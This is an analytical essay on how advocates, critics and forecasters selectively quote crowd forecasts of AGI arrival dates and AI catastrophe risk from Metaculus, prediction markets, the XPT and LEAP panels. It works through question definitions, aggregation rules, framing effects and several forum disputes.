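# Selective citation of crowd forecasts in debates about AI

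## The crowd forecasts people quote about AI

A crowd forecast is a single probability or date that a website or research group computes from many people's forecasts of the same question. In arguments about artificial intelligence (AI), people mostly quote forecasts of how likely advanced AI is to cause a catastrophe and how soon artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive. AGI means roughly AI that matches people across most intellectual work. *Less Noise, More Truth*, a short account by the forecasting platform Metaculus of its own methods, places the date of AGI among the site's most cited questions. AI risk advocates, who want strong precautions against a catastrophe, quote these forecasts, and so do accelerationists, who want faster development and few restrictions. Critics who doubt that AGI is near or dangerous also quote them, as do AI companies.

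People who quote crowd forecasts about AI have many published numbers to choose from. In the second half of 2026, forecasters on one Metaculus page gave even odds of the first "weakly general" AI system by 3 September 2027 and put the chance of human extinction five years after AGI at 1%. A speaker could truthfully quote the date alone to suggest urgency or the 1% alone to reassure.

Both sentences leave out a lot. About 1,800 people had forecast the date, and 168 had forecast the chance of extinction. The date refers to four fairly narrow tests. The 1% covers only outright extinction and assumes AGI has arrived. A contributor to the discussion of *Update to Samotsvety AGI timelines*, on the Effective Altruism Forum, objected to splitting the problem this way, because AI could cause a catastrophe without first meeting anyone's definition of AGI.

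### How a crowd forecast is made

Anyone can sign up to Metaculus and enter a forecast. To combine the forecasts, Metaculus keeps only the latest one from each person and ranks these from oldest (n = 1) to newest. The forecast at rank n gets a weight proportional to e^√n, so newer forecasts count for more. For a yes-or-no question, the site publishes the weighted median, the probability with half the weight on either side. For a date question, each forecaster spreads probability over a range of dates, and the site merges these distributions into one.

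With 1,800 standing forecasts, the newest 57 or so carry half of the total weight. As a rough rule, √N people have to enter or revise a forecast to substantially shift the result on a question with N forecasters, or about 42 people for 1,800 forecasters. By default, the site also withdraws a forecast after a tenth of the question's planned lifetime unless the forecaster updates or reaffirms it, so the number of forecasters shown beside an old question may be larger than the number whose forecasts count toward the current result.

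In an example from the site's FAQ, Alex says 80% and Bailey 60%, so the crowd forecast, which is the median, is 70%. Cedar joins on the second day with 20%, and the median drops to 60%. Bailey withdraws after the third day, and it drops to 50%. The crowd forecast has fallen twenty points although none of the three has changed their mind. With hundreds of forecasters, any one arrival has much less effect, but a headline such as "forecasters now expect AGI sooner" can still partly reflect changes in who is forecasting.

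Metaculus summarises a date forecast with the 25th percentile, the median and the 75th percentile, which are the dates by which the crowd gives the event a 25%, 50% and 75% chance of happening. Some people also quote the 10th percentile. In the second half of 2026, the forecast for the first general AI system had a 25th percentile of 26 March 2028, a median of 8 November 2030 and a 75th percentile of October 2036. Someone quoting this forecast can therefore say that there is a one in four chance of general AI by March 2028, or that there is a one in four chance of waiting until after October 2036, and these give very different impressions of the same forecast.

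In a prediction market, traders buy and sell a contract that pays, say, one dollar if an event happens, and people read a price of 30 cents as a 30% chance. Kalshi and Polymarket run such markets with real money. Manifold uses play money and lets users create markets. A trader who stakes more moves the price more, whereas on Metaculus a person's influence depends on how recently they forecast. Metaculus forecasters compete for medals, leaderboard places and some cash prizes.

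A known weakness of long-dated contracts is that their prices can stay above what most traders believe, because betting against them ties up money for years. Suppose a contract on AGI before 2035 trades at 8 cents and a trader thinks the true chance is 4%. Betting against it ties up 92 cents for an expected profit of 4 cents, which a savings account would easily beat over the same period. Few people will make that bet unless the exchange pays interest on the stake.

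People also often cite the Forecasting Research Institute and Samotsvety. The Forecasting Research Institute is a nonprofit that selects the members of its forecasting panels. It held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) in 2022. On its current panel, LEAP, experts, superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions about AI. Superforecasters are people with top records in forecasting tournaments, which mostly cover near-term political and economic events. Samotsvety is a small team of forecasters with very strong records who have worked on AI more than most superforecasters have.

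The Metaculus crowd has a good record on questions that have resolved, but it is hard to say how far to trust crowd forecasts about AGI. The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the average squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). Lower is better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. On questions that resolved in 2021, the Metaculus crowd scored 0.108. According to Metaculus, the crowd also finished in the 99.5th percentile of a large annual prediction contest in 2023 and the 97.7th in 2024. These results mostly concern events with clear outcomes a year or so away. They are decent evidence that the crowd can forecast elections, but much weaker evidence that it can predict when a technology nobody has seen will arrive.

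### The two Metaculus questions on AGI

Much of the quoting goes back to two questions with similar titles. The weak AGI question concerns the date when somebody devises, tests and publicly announces the first "weakly general" AI system. Its resolution criteria, the written conditions that decide how the question is settled, require one system to do all of the following:

- pass a Turing test, in which judges try to tell the machine from a person in conversation, of the kind that would have won the silver award of the Loebner Prize, a former chatbot competition;
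- score at least 90% on a robust version of the Winograd Schema Challenge, a set of sentences in which the reader needs common sense to work out what a pronoun refers to;
- reach the 75th percentile of human students on the mathematics section of the SAT, the American college entrance exam, working from images of the pages and with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data;
- learn the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge from the screen and the ordinary controls, and explore all 24 rooms, in less than 100 hours of play.

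The general AI question is stricter. A comment under a Manifold market, *In what year will we have AGI*, condenses its criteria into four items, and again a single system has to manage every one:

- a long Turing test with informed judges who actively try to catch the machine out;
- assembling a model car from the instructions that a human buyer would get;
- at least 75% in every subject of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across academic and professional fields, and 90% on average;
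- at least 90% on the first attempt at APPS, a collection of programming problems.

The system must also be "unified" on both questions, so a developer cannot bolt four specialist programs together and announce AGI.

Metaculus listed the two questions side by side at some point between July and October 2026, when neither had resolved. Both medians had shifted to much earlier dates since June.

| | June 2026 | Between July and October 2026 |
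|---|---|---|
| Weak AGI, median | 23 June 2028 | 3 September 2027 |
| Weak AGI, 25th to 75th percentile | 11 November 2026 to March 2032 | 23 September 2026 to 1 November 2029 |
| General AI, median | February 2033 | 8 November 2030 |
| General AI, 25th to 75th percentile | 20 March 2029 to June 2041 | 26 March 2028 to October 2036 |

A question's wording can in principle change too. Metaculus lets its administrators edit a question at any time, though it promises to take great care with the resolution terms once people have started forecasting. Administrators can also annul a question if events leave no clear answer under its terms.

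Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026) relayed a February 2026 post in which Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton School, counted three of the weak AGI question's four items as done. He credited GPT-4.5 with the Turing test, GPT-3 with the Winograd schemas and GPT-4 with the SAT, which left only the Atari game, from 1984. This is an informal, second-hand tally, and it spreads the passes over three models, whereas the question requires a single model to pass all four. If the tally is roughly right, though, the much-quoted date for "weakly general AI" now depends largely on when somebody gets a general-purpose model through that game and documents the result. That is a reasonable thing to forecast, but it isn't what most readers will take "AGI by 2027" to mean.

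80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of expert forecasts by a careers nonprofit that concentrates on AI, argues that the definition in the general AI question is too strict in one way and too loose in another. It is too strict because it includes robotics, which lags behind, so AI might do most remote office work years before it can build the car. It is too loose because it doesn't test long projects or new scientific ideas, so a system could meet it without being able to do most remote jobs. In the discussion under *In what year will we have AGI*, one participant thought nobody would ever run the demanding kind of Turing test, and wanted to drop that requirement.

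Some forecasters may also be answering their own idea of AGI and not the written conditions. Nobody knows how many.

Other sites use different criteria for AGI. Manifold's *AGI When?*, the market behind the countdown clock on that site's AI page, requires only a high-quality adversarial Turing test, with no car or exam. Another Manifold market defines AGI as the ability, in theory, to perform any intellectual task that a human can. *Forecasting AGI*, a post on the Alignment Forum, compared that second market with Metaculus and suggested that the different criteria could explain the gap between their predictions. The post found Manifold's wording more subjective but closer to what AGI means. I think a stricter test is easier to settle but less like what people are arguing about.

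### What counts as selective citation

Selective citation means quoting a forecast that supports one's case while leaving out equally relevant ones that do not. The quoted number can be accurate, and the person quoting it may not intend to mislead. Someone who sees only one forecast, because friends and favourite writers share no others, will cite selectively without noticing.

Three checks help to identify it, and the cases in later sections go through them:

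1. What comparable forecasts existed on that date?
2. Did the person disclose them, or at least say that others disagreed?
3. Did the person keep quoting the source after it moved the other way?

Deciding whether two forecasts are comparable takes judgement. In June 2026, alongside the 1% for extinction, Metaculus showed a 30% chance that an AI catastrophe, if one occurs, would reduce the human population by 95% or more. Omitting the 30% doesn't make citing the 1% dishonest, because the 30% assumes that a catastrophe is already happening, while the 1% assumes only that AGI has arrived. A fair comparison needs the same event, a similar deadline and the same condition, and few pairs of AI forecasts meet that standard exactly. When they don't, the most one can ask is that the speaker state the condition attached to the number.

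A headline or a social media post has room for one figure, so a single omission there is weak evidence of selective citation. The same omission is much stronger evidence in a long report, or across twenty posts that all lean one way.

The check on later behaviour is probably the most telling, because the source stays the same and only its forecast changes. If someone quotes the general AI median because Metaculus has a good record, that reason applies equally whether the median moves later or earlier. People can have decent grounds for dropping a source, such as discovering a flaw in the question, but the flaw should have mattered just as much when the number was convenient. If someone merely stops mentioning the median, that is weak evidence of selective citation, since they may have stopped writing about the subject.

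Choosing one source over others is often sensible, but it becomes selective citation when the reason depends on what the source predicts. A better record on AI questions is a sound reason because readers can check it, though the results may contradict common opinion. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored several groups against about 18 months of actual progress and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated it most. AI experts did better but still expected progress to be slower than it was, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd is not a neutral judge, since he sits on the LEAP panel and was scoring some of his own forecasts too. Still, anyone who prefers superforecasters on AI timelines because of their record in geopolitics has to account for his finding. It is much weaker evidence about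 forecasts of extinction, which nobody can score in the same way.

80,000 Hours is a fair example of disclosure by an organisation with a strong view. Its review compares Metaculus with company leaders, AI researchers, the XPT superforecasters and Samotsvety, and lists the weaknesses of each, including that Metaculus probably attracts people who are unusually interested in AI. It reports that the Metaculus dates moved two years later over the year to February 2026, even though this ran against the article's theme of shrinking timelines. The review was only partly updated. The text gives a 25% chance of AGI by 2029, while the summary table still has the January 2025 figure of 2027, though the table is dated, so a careful reader can see what happened.

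## How far the published forecasts differ

A writer can quote crowd forecasts of catastrophe from AI this century ranging from one in 30 million to 25%, and median dates for AGI ranging from 2027 to 2060. Some of this spread is disagreement between people who considered much the same question. The rest comes from differences in what they forecast, how they defined AGI, when they answered, and whether they had to write a percentage or odds.

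In the table, a slash separates two answers that belong together.

| Forecast | Date | Forecasters | What they forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | around 2024 | Metaculus users | Human extinction by 2100, any cause |
| 12.16% / 3.66% | around 2024 | Metaculus users, combined in two ways | Population falls by more than 95% by 2100, any cause |
| 9.3% to 50% | around 2024 | Metaculus users | Existential risk from AGI, depending on when it arrives |
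| About 2% | 2022 | Metaculus users | AI wipes out all or nearly all of humanity by 2100 |
| 25% | 2022 | Samotsvety | Takeover by misaligned AI by 2100 |
| 0.38% / 3% | October 2022 | XPT: 88 superforecasters / 29 AI experts | AI leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive by 2100 |
| 2% / 10% | May to June 2026 | LEAP experts | AI kills over 10% of people within five years, by 2100, after slow / rapid AI progress |
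| 5% / 1 in 15 million | 2022 or 2023 | 912 college graduates | Human extinction by 2100, as a percentage / as odds |
| 2028 / 2040 | October 2022 | Metaculus users | Weak AGI / general AI |
| 2060 | October 2022 | XPT: 32 to 34 superforecasters | One system that passes four tests, none of them robotic |
| 13% by 2070 | November 2022 to February 2023 | 78 XPT superforecasters | Cheap AI that can fully replace human labour |
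| 31% by 2030 | January 2023 | Samotsvety | AI that passes a very demanding Turing test |
| 2033 | February 2026 | Metaculus, nearly 2,000 | General AI |
| 2050 / 2047 | April to May 2026 | LEAP experts / superforecasters | AI that outperforms strong professionals at nearly all non-physical work |
| 15 April 2030 | December 2026 | Metaculus, about 1,900 | General AI |

### Questions that sound alike

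Around 2024, forecasters on the busiest Metaculus question on human extinction put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 0.3%. The site's Ragnarök series implied a 12.16% chance that the population would fall by more than 95% by then. That figure comes from multiplying the answers to a chain of questions about how likely a global catastrophe is, what would cause it and how many people it would kill. Forecasts on a separate group of questions, about existential risk from AGI, ranged from 9.3% to 50% depending on when AGI arrives.

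A 95% fall would leave about 400 million people alive, so forecasters can consistently rate it likelier than extinction. But anyone who accepts both 0.3% for extinction and 12.16% for such a fall must think humanity would survive about 39 out of 40 such collapses, at least until 2100. The AGI figures are harder to reconcile with the 0.3%. If AGI is almost certain to arrive this century and carries only the lowest of those risks, 9.3%, then at most about one in 31 of the resulting existential catastrophes can end in extinction by 2100. This isn't strictly a contradiction, because an existential catastrophe can also mean something like a permanent loss of human control. The likelier explanation is that different people answered different questions and few of them checked whether the answers were consistent.

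Metaculus also published a second combined forecast at the time, which gave more weight to forecasters with better records. With that version, the Ragnarök chain came to 3.66%. Two people could therefore quote figures that differed by a factor of more than three, even though both came from the same forecasters answering the same questions. The version weighted by record scored only slightly better than the ordinary one. In 2022, its average log score on yes-or-no questions at resolution was 0.438, against 0.426 for the ordinary version (higher is better).

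Extinction questions have a scoring problem too. If humans die out, no one will be left to penalize a forecast of 0.3%. A forecaster who believes the risk is 10% but cares only about scores that get recorded therefore does best by answering zero. Metaculus users have joked about doing this, but it's unclear whether many have done it.

An assumption attached to the question can also change the forecast considerably. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports the chance LEAP experts gave that AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period by 2100. The median was 2% if AI progress to 2030 is slow, with AI a capable assistant to human workers, and 10% if it is rapid, with AI matching or beating the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks. For a catastrophe by 2030, the medians were 0.08% and 1%. The same panel gave both sets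 of answers in the same survey, so two people who quote 2% and 10% may agree about the risk and only be assuming different rates of progress. A reader who sees only the number can't tell which rate it assumes.

### Groups that really do disagree

Samotsvety's 25% is about 12 times the roughly 2% on Metaculus. The two forecasts are for different events, since a misaligned AI could take control without killing nearly everyone. That probably explains part of the gap, but it would explain all of it only if an AI that took control would rarely kill nearly everyone.

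The Samotsvety member who published the 25% forecast gave Metaculus little weight on AI because its users have an incentive to make shallow forecasts on many questions. He guessed that fewer than a fifth of those forecasting on AI had done the equivalent of reading one long report on AI risk. 80,000 Hours objects that Samotsvety's members are more strongly selected for thinking AI is a big deal than the XPT superforecasters are. Both objections seem fair, but neither shows which forecast is closer to the truth, and that may not be settled until 2100.

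A cleaner comparison is possible for 31 October 2022, when the XPT closed, because there is a record of the Metaculus forecasts from that day. Hadshar's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, written with the Forecasting Research Institute, gives the tournament's definition of "advanced AI". Its four tests resemble those of the general AI question on Metaculus, except that the system has to learn Montezuma's Revenge instead of assembling a model car. Hadshar judged these criteria harder than those of the weak AGI question and easier than those of the general AI question. The Metaculus medians that day were 2028 for weak AGI and 2040 for general AI, so if the XPT superforecasters had shared the Metaculus crowd's view of AI progress, their median should have fallen between those years. Their median was 2060. An easier test than general AI ought to have an earlier date, so the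 difference in wording can't explain the gap, and at least 20 years of it is real disagreement. The nine AI experts who answered had a median of 2046, also later than either Metaculus date. These are small samples, and the superforecasters' 90% range ran from 2035 to 2120.

80,000 Hours says the XPT used the same definition as Metaculus. It says the same of Samotsvety's early 2023 forecast, which it reports as about 28% by 2030. Hadshar reports Samotsvety's forecast as 31% by 2030 and gives a different definition, a system that can pass an adversarial Turing test against a person in the top 5% who has access to experts. The difference in definition matters more than the gap of about three percentage points. Readers who compare the groups using a summary table may think that only the forecasters differ, when the event being forecast differs too.

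Disagreement about when AGI will arrive also contributes to disagreement about risk. In a companion post on AI risk, Hadshar reports a survey that XPT forecasters answered after the tournament. The superforecasters who took part had put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 0.225%, and the AI experts had put it at 2%. When asked to assume that AGI arrives by 2070, the two groups gave median chances of extinction by 2100 of 1% and 6%. So the superforecasters' low figure partly reflects doubt that AGI will come in time. But most of the disagreement remains under that assumption, since the ratio between the groups falls only from about nine to six. The comparison is a little rough because the follow-up question covered extinction from any cause.

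A group's median also doesn't show how much its members disagree. In the XPT's published data, the highest superforecaster estimate of the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 was about 100 billion times the lowest nonzero estimate. A speaker who cites individual superforecasters therefore has a much wider range of figures to choose from than one who cites only medians.

### What people mean by AGI

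The latest median date in recent use comes from LEAP. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gives 2050 for AGI and the median superforecaster 2047. AGI here means a commercially available system that can outperform the 90th-percentile human professional on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in each mainly non-physical occupation. It must also cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

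Panelists first gave the chance that more than half of the LEAP panel will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. The median answer was 80%. They then gave a date on the assumption that this happens, and the median was 2050. A headline such as "experts expect AGI by 2050" omits the assumption. Taking the medians at face value, the experts' overall chance of AGI by 2050 is 80% of 50%, or 40%. The overall chance reaches 50% at the 62.5th percentile of the conditional forecast, since 0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5. That is around 2057, halfway between the median of 2050 and the 75th percentile of 2065. This estimate is approximate because the 80% and the dates are medians across people, not one person's complete forecast.

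The general AI median on Metaculus was 2033 in both February and June 2026, so the date of the survey explains almost none of the 17-year gap with LEAP. The definitions could explain a lot, since LEAP's covers every office profession and the Metaculus tests don't, though LEAP's leaves out physical work such as assembling the model car in the Metaculus tests. The forecasters are also different people. Nobody can tell from these two numbers alone how much of the gap comes from the definitions and how much from disagreement.

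The XPT superforecasters answered under several definitions, and their forecasts give some idea of how much the definition matters. They put the median date for the four-test system at 2060, but in the survey after the tournament they gave a 13% chance of AGI by 2070. That survey defined AGI as cheap AI that can fully substitute for human labour, or an equally profound transformation. They gave a 3.8% chance of economic growth above 15% in a single year by 2070. Someone could therefore cite the same group for "50% by 2060" or "13% by 2070", depending on what they call AGI.

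Careless answers may explain part of that difference. The follow-up survey offered no reward for accuracy, and Hadshar found some inconsistent answers in it. For example, about 26% of the superforecasters put the chance of AGI by 2070 at 50% or more, but about 38% agreed that AGI will arise within 50 years, which is nearly the same deadline.

As 80,000 Hours describes the 2023 survey, published AI researchers gave a 50% chance that AI could do every task better or more cheaply than humans by 2047, but only a 20% chance that it could automate all occupations by 2079. A speaker can cite "thousands of AI researchers" for either forecast. An occupation consists of tasks, so the second date should not be decades after the first unless people expect to keep some jobs for humans by choice.

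LEAP's use of panel agreement adds another possible confusion, because panelists are partly forecasting one another's opinions. A contributor to the discussion of *Introducing LEAP* (2025) objected that an earlier report had presented 23% as the probability of rapid AI progress by 2030. The average expert had instead predicted that 23% of panelists would pick the rapid scenario as the best match for the state of AI. The Forecasting Research Institute then corrected its wording. An expert could be certain that progress will be moderate and still expect 23% of colleagues to call it rapid.

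In *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, a Korean blog post on whether "AGI 2027" can ever be scored, Lee (2026) compared LEAP with two forecasts that do not come from crowds. An investor's annual *State of AI Report* predicted "AGI 2027", and the AI Futures Project gave mid-2028 or mid-2030, depending on the author, for AI that can take over the coding at an AI company. The dates are up to 23 years apart. Lee warned against comparing them directly, since the AI Futures Project forecast concerns only coding and the *State of AI* prediction has no definition. LEAP has the latest date and the most specific definition, and Lee pointed out that with a loose enough definition, someone could say AGI is already here.

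### The same question on different days

Metaculus opened its general AI question, *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?* (2020), in August 2020. The median forecast was then about 50 years away, according to 80,000 Hours. It had fallen to 2040 by the end of October 2022 and to 4 April 2030 by early 2025. Over the following year it moved later, to 2033. It was still 2033 in June 2026, but had dropped to late 2030 by October. In early December 2026, it was 15 April 2030.

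The median is therefore within two weeks of where it was in early 2025. Someone who compares those two dates can accurately say that forecasters have not changed their minds in nearly two years. It would be equally accurate to say that AGI has come almost three years closer since February 2026, or to have said in that month that it was receding.

The claim that nothing has changed is the most misleading of them, because time has passed without general AI arriving. The early 2025 forecast had a 25th percentile of 10 October 2026, so the crowd gave a one in four chance that the question would resolve by then, and it didn't. If forecasters had learned nothing else, they should have removed that quarter of the probability and scaled up the rest in proportion. The new median would then be the old 62.5th percentile, which lies between the old median of April 2030 and the old 75th percentile of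 April 2038, so roughly 2033 or 2034. A median of April 2030 in December 2026 therefore means that the crowd has become considerably more optimistic about the speed of progress since early 2025, or that more optimistic people have joined it. The number of forecasters on the question rose from 1,499 to about 1,900 over the period, and the published medians don't distinguish between the two explanations. Part of the earlier shift to 2033 may likewise have come from the passage of time alone.

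The weak AGI question moved even faster at first. The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*, a 2023 news report, gave the median at that time as January 2026. It had been October 2042 about a year earlier and 2050 in early 2020. The question was still open months after January 2026, but this is weak evidence against the crowd's forecast, since a median date passes without the event half the time even when forecasts are perfectly calibrated. The shifts in the median show how quickly a quoted date can become outdated. An article that gave the crowd's median in early 2022 would have been almost 17 years off the crowd's new median a year later.

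### Percentages and odds

The largest difference in the table comes from a single group. The Forecasting Research Institute asked 912 college graduates about the risks that the XPT covered. Their median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5%, and their median for extinction caused by AI was 2%. Both figures fell between those of the superforecasters and the experts.

The researchers then asked the same people again, this time showing them about ten examples of known probabilities, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), a person dying from lightning (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). Participants answered by filling in X in "a 1-in-X chance". The median for extinction this century fell to 1 in 15 million from any cause and 1 in 30 million from AI, both less likely than the newborn becoming president. These medians are 750,000 and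 600,000 times lower than the first ones.

The experiment changed both the format and the examples, so it can't show how much each contributed. In the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger, the institute's research director, described a follow-up on the examples. When the team removed those with the lowest probabilities, several participants chose the lowest probability still on the list. He thought they might be badly calibrated, or might just be trying to say that the risk is very low.

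He also recalled an interview in which Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, said she had to be an optimist about AI causing human extinction and then put the chance at about 15%. People who use numbers this way may hold the same opinion whether they answer 15% or one in a million. Anyone who quotes the public's 2% to show that ordinary people are worried about AI, or its 1 in 30 million to show that they aren't, is reading far too much into the answers.

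As of September 2024, the institute had not tried the experiment on superforecasters or AI experts. Both groups are more used to small probabilities, and many of their members already had views on the question, so the effect on them should be smaller. Even a shift a thousandth as large would still change their forecasts by a factor of several hundred, which is a good reason to be careful with any extinction forecast below a few percent, including those from respected groups.

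Wording alone had a much smaller effect on AI researchers. In 2023, AI Impacts randomly assigned respondents one of three versions of the extinction question, and every version had a median of 5% or 10%, according to the *FAQ* about its surveys. However, the median was higher for extinction or similar disempowerment caused by "human inability to control" advanced AI than for the same outcome caused by AI advances of any kind, even though the first event is a special case of the second. Different people answered the two versions, so this doesn't show that any individual was inconsistent. The test didn't include odds, so it provides little evidence about whether researchers would have given far lower figures in that format.

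### The arithmetic of picking the extreme

Choosing the most convenient forecast is misleading even when every forecast is good. Suppose five groups forecast the same quantity, and their errors are independent and normally distributed around zero, so each group is right on average. The highest forecast will be too high unless all five are too low, which happens one time in 32.

For n forecasts, the average amount by which the highest overstates the truth is σ multiplied by

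n ∫ z φ(z) Φ(z)ⁿ⁻¹ dz

Here φ(z) is the standard normal density, and Φ(z)ⁿ⁻¹ is the chance that all the other forecasts are below z. We multiply by n because any of the forecasts could be the highest. The integral runs over all values of z. The result is about 0.56 for two forecasts, 1.16 for five and 1.54 for ten.

If the true date is 2040 and forecasts vary around it with a standard deviation of five years, the earliest of five forecasts will on average be about 2034 and the latest about 2046. Two opponents who each quote their favourite will be nearly 12 years apart, even if both quote accurately and the forecasters differ only by ordinary error. With ten forecasts to choose from, the gap grows to more than 15 years. A plain average of the five would have no bias and a standard deviation of only about 2.2 years.

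Forecasts of small probabilities are spread more evenly on a logarithmic scale. If one standard deviation on that scale is a factor of three, the highest of five forecasts will typically be too high by a factor of about 3.6, and the highest of ten by about 5.4.

Real forecasters read the same news and often each other's forecasts, so their errors are not independent. If every pair of errors has a correlation of ρ, the expected overstatement is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). At a correlation of 0.5, the highest of five forecasts is too high by 0.82 standard deviations instead of 1.16. A speaker therefore gains less by choosing among forecasts with shared errors, but averaging the forecasts doesn't remove those errors. The calculation also assumes that all five forecasts concern the same event. A speaker who can switch between extinction and takeover, or between passing four tests and replacing all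 human labour, has a wider range of forecasts to choose from than these figures suggest.

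## How AI risk advocates quote crowd forecasts

AI risk advocates want governments and companies to act soon, so an early date for AGI helps their case more than a late one. The documented disputes over their use of crowd forecasts are mostly about dates. Several took place on the Effective Altruism Forum, where readers challenged a number and the author replied.

### Putting the 10% date in the headline

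People usually quote the median date for AGI. In *AI Risk timelines* (5 January 2026), Greg_Colbourn argued that the headline should instead be the date by which AGI has a 10% chance of arriving, and that a global treaty banning superintelligent AI should have the same date as its deadline. By his reading, that date was 2026.

He based his case on the stakes. He argued that AGI could take over the work of improving AI, and that superintelligence would soon follow. He also argued that nobody will know how to control such a system by the end of 2026, and that an uncontrolled one would probably kill everyone. A treaty timed for the median date would have a 50% chance of coming too late. He adapted an analogy from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which aliens email to say they will arrive in 50 years. In the adapted version, astronomers spot an object with a 10% chance of being a spacecraft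 that lands this year. He thought people would do far more about it than they are doing about AI, though he admitted in a footnote that they might just argue about whether the 10% was right.

80,000 Hours makes a similar argument about AI researchers. It says that if 30% of experts say your plane will explode and 70% say it won't, their disagreement isn't a good reason to board.

A simple model shows when the 10% date is the right deadline. Suppose each year that the treaty comes too early costs E, for example in delayed benefits from AI, and each year that it comes too late costs L. If p is the chance that AGI arrives before the treaty, then postponing the treaty slightly saves E with probability 1 − p and costs L with probability p. The best date is where these balance:

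p = E / (E + L)

The median is the right deadline only if being late is exactly as bad as being early, and the 10% date is right if being late is nine times as bad. Someone who expects lateness to be fatal presumably thinks the ratio is much higher than nine, and at 99 to 1 the deadline should be the 1% date. The model is crude because it assumes that the harm from being late grows every year, which isn't true of extinction. But it suggests that high stakes are a good reason to look at early dates, though not to stop at 10% in particular.

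The 10% came from a website that combines forecasts from Metaculus, Manifold and Kalshi into one date with an 80% range, which leaves roughly a 10% chance that AGI arrives before the range begins. The range began in 2027, so Greg_Colbourn concluded that AGI had a 10% chance of arriving in 2026. This is correct if "2027" meant 1 January, but if the site had rounded a later date to the year, the 10% date could be up to twelve months later. He acknowledged that other forecasts put the 10% date in 2027, and replied that having only 18 months would still be a crisis.

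Combining the forecasts also hides how much they differ. In June 2026, the date by which the crowd gave a 25% chance of the event was more than two years earlier on the weak AGI question than on the general AI question. A combined 10% for "AGI in 2026" isn't the probability of either event.

#### What the questions measure

The most detailed objection came from the commenter fergusq, who pointed out that none of the tests in the Metaculus questions shows that a system is dangerous. Apart from the Turing test, the weak AGI question consists of narrow tasks. A system that does them well might be good at nothing else, and a company could build one just to get press coverage for its "AGI".

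Greg_Colbourn agreed that his post had skipped a step and added the claim that AGI would automate AI development. He also defended the questions, saying that they require one unified system and that a system that can do four such different things would be able to do many others. The commenter replied that "unified" excludes a bundle of separate programs but not a single network trained on exactly those tasks. Someone could fine-tune GPT-5 on SAT questions, Winograd schemas and Montezuma's Revenge, and have one network that does all three and can describe what it is doing. Greg_Colbourn accepted this but noted that nobody seemed to have done it.

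The author and the commenter then discussed what a better question would be. The author suggested that the most relevant ability is doing AI research as well as the top staff at AI companies. But by the time anyone could settle that question, it might be too late to act on the answer. The commenter favoured forecasting automated AI research directly but warned that it is hard to define. Metaculus users already forecast when an AI could build a programming system that can itself write a speech-transcription system from scratch. Some users argued that AI can already do this, because standard code and public datasets are enough. Others seem to assume that the AI must invent a new design.

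The objection is a good reason not to treat the 10% date as the start of the danger, but it doesn't show that the danger starts later. An AI system could automate AI research before anyone has tested it on Montezuma's Revenge or asked it to build a model car. In that case, the Metaculus date would be too late for a treaty.

#### What readers hear

Another commenter, Marcus Abramovitch, put the chance of AGI in 2026 and the chance of doom if AGI arrives at no more than 10% each. Multiplying the two gives at most a 1% chance of doom from AGI built that year. That is still an enormous risk if doom means everybody dies, and Abramovitch regards AI risk as among the most important things to work on. But that estimate is a much weaker basis for saying that a treaty has to be in place within months.

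Greg_Colbourn answered that "a lot of informed people" do give higher figures, and cited the combined forecast. That forecast covers only when AGI will arrive, so it doesn't support his view of how likely doom is. It also doesn't show that many people give at least 10% for 2026, because an average of 10% could come from a fifth of forecasters giving 50% and the rest giving close to 0%. Greg_Colbourn also suggested that people may reject such forecasts to stay sane. Abramovitch said his view came from base rates and examining current systems.

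Readers may also take "10% this year" to mean "this year". According to the reference site Longterm Wiki, the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, complained that journalists had reported 2027 as a confident forecast for the arrival of AGI. Its members had never been confident in that date, which was only their most likely single year. The Guardian, the Washington Post and the Independent then compared 2027 with the group's new median, as if both were the same kind of estimate. If reporters confuse a most likely year with an expectation, a 10% date in a headline is likely to be misunderstood even more.

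That confusion would later damage advocates' credibility. If the chance of AGI were a steady 10% a year, a 10% forecast for the year ahead would be correct every January, and there would still be a 35% chance of ten years in a row without AGI. Anyone who had heard those forecasts as predictions of imminent AGI would count ten failures. The general AI question was still open in early December 2026, which is almost no evidence against a 10% forecast.

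The post discloses its choices fairly well. It states that the median is the usual choice, links to its source and mentions the possible later date. It also updates a post from 2022, so the author didn't invent the 10% rule when the median became inconvenient. The main omission is that the early end of the range had moved two years later in less than a year, which an author who thinks early dates matter most should have told readers. In early 2025, the Metaculus crowd gave general AI a 25% chance of arriving by 10 October 2026. By the end of October 2025, about ten weeks before the post, the date with a 25% chance was 13 October 2028, according to the list of related questions on the page for *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (Anthony, 2020).

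### Calling the Metaculus crowd experts

AISafety.info, a project by volunteers and specialists that publishes introductions to AI risk, says that experts generally expect human-level AI "in your lifetime". Below this answer, its page *When do experts think human-level AI will be created?* listed the June 2024 Metaculus medians (2031 for general AI and 2027 for weak AGI) alongside a survey of AI researchers and the views of well-known scientists.

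A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that the Metaculus forecasts in an article weren't expert predictions, because anyone can forecast on Metaculus. The authors agreed that it would be wrong to call them that and promised to make the article clearer. They defended including Metaculus because of its track record, which they thought compared well with that of real prediction markets, and offered to explain this in a footnote. The reader wanted the explanation in the main text, since people who don't know Metaculus would assume that a forecast listed under "experts" comes from experts. The reader also asked the authors to explain who Samotsvety's forecasters are.

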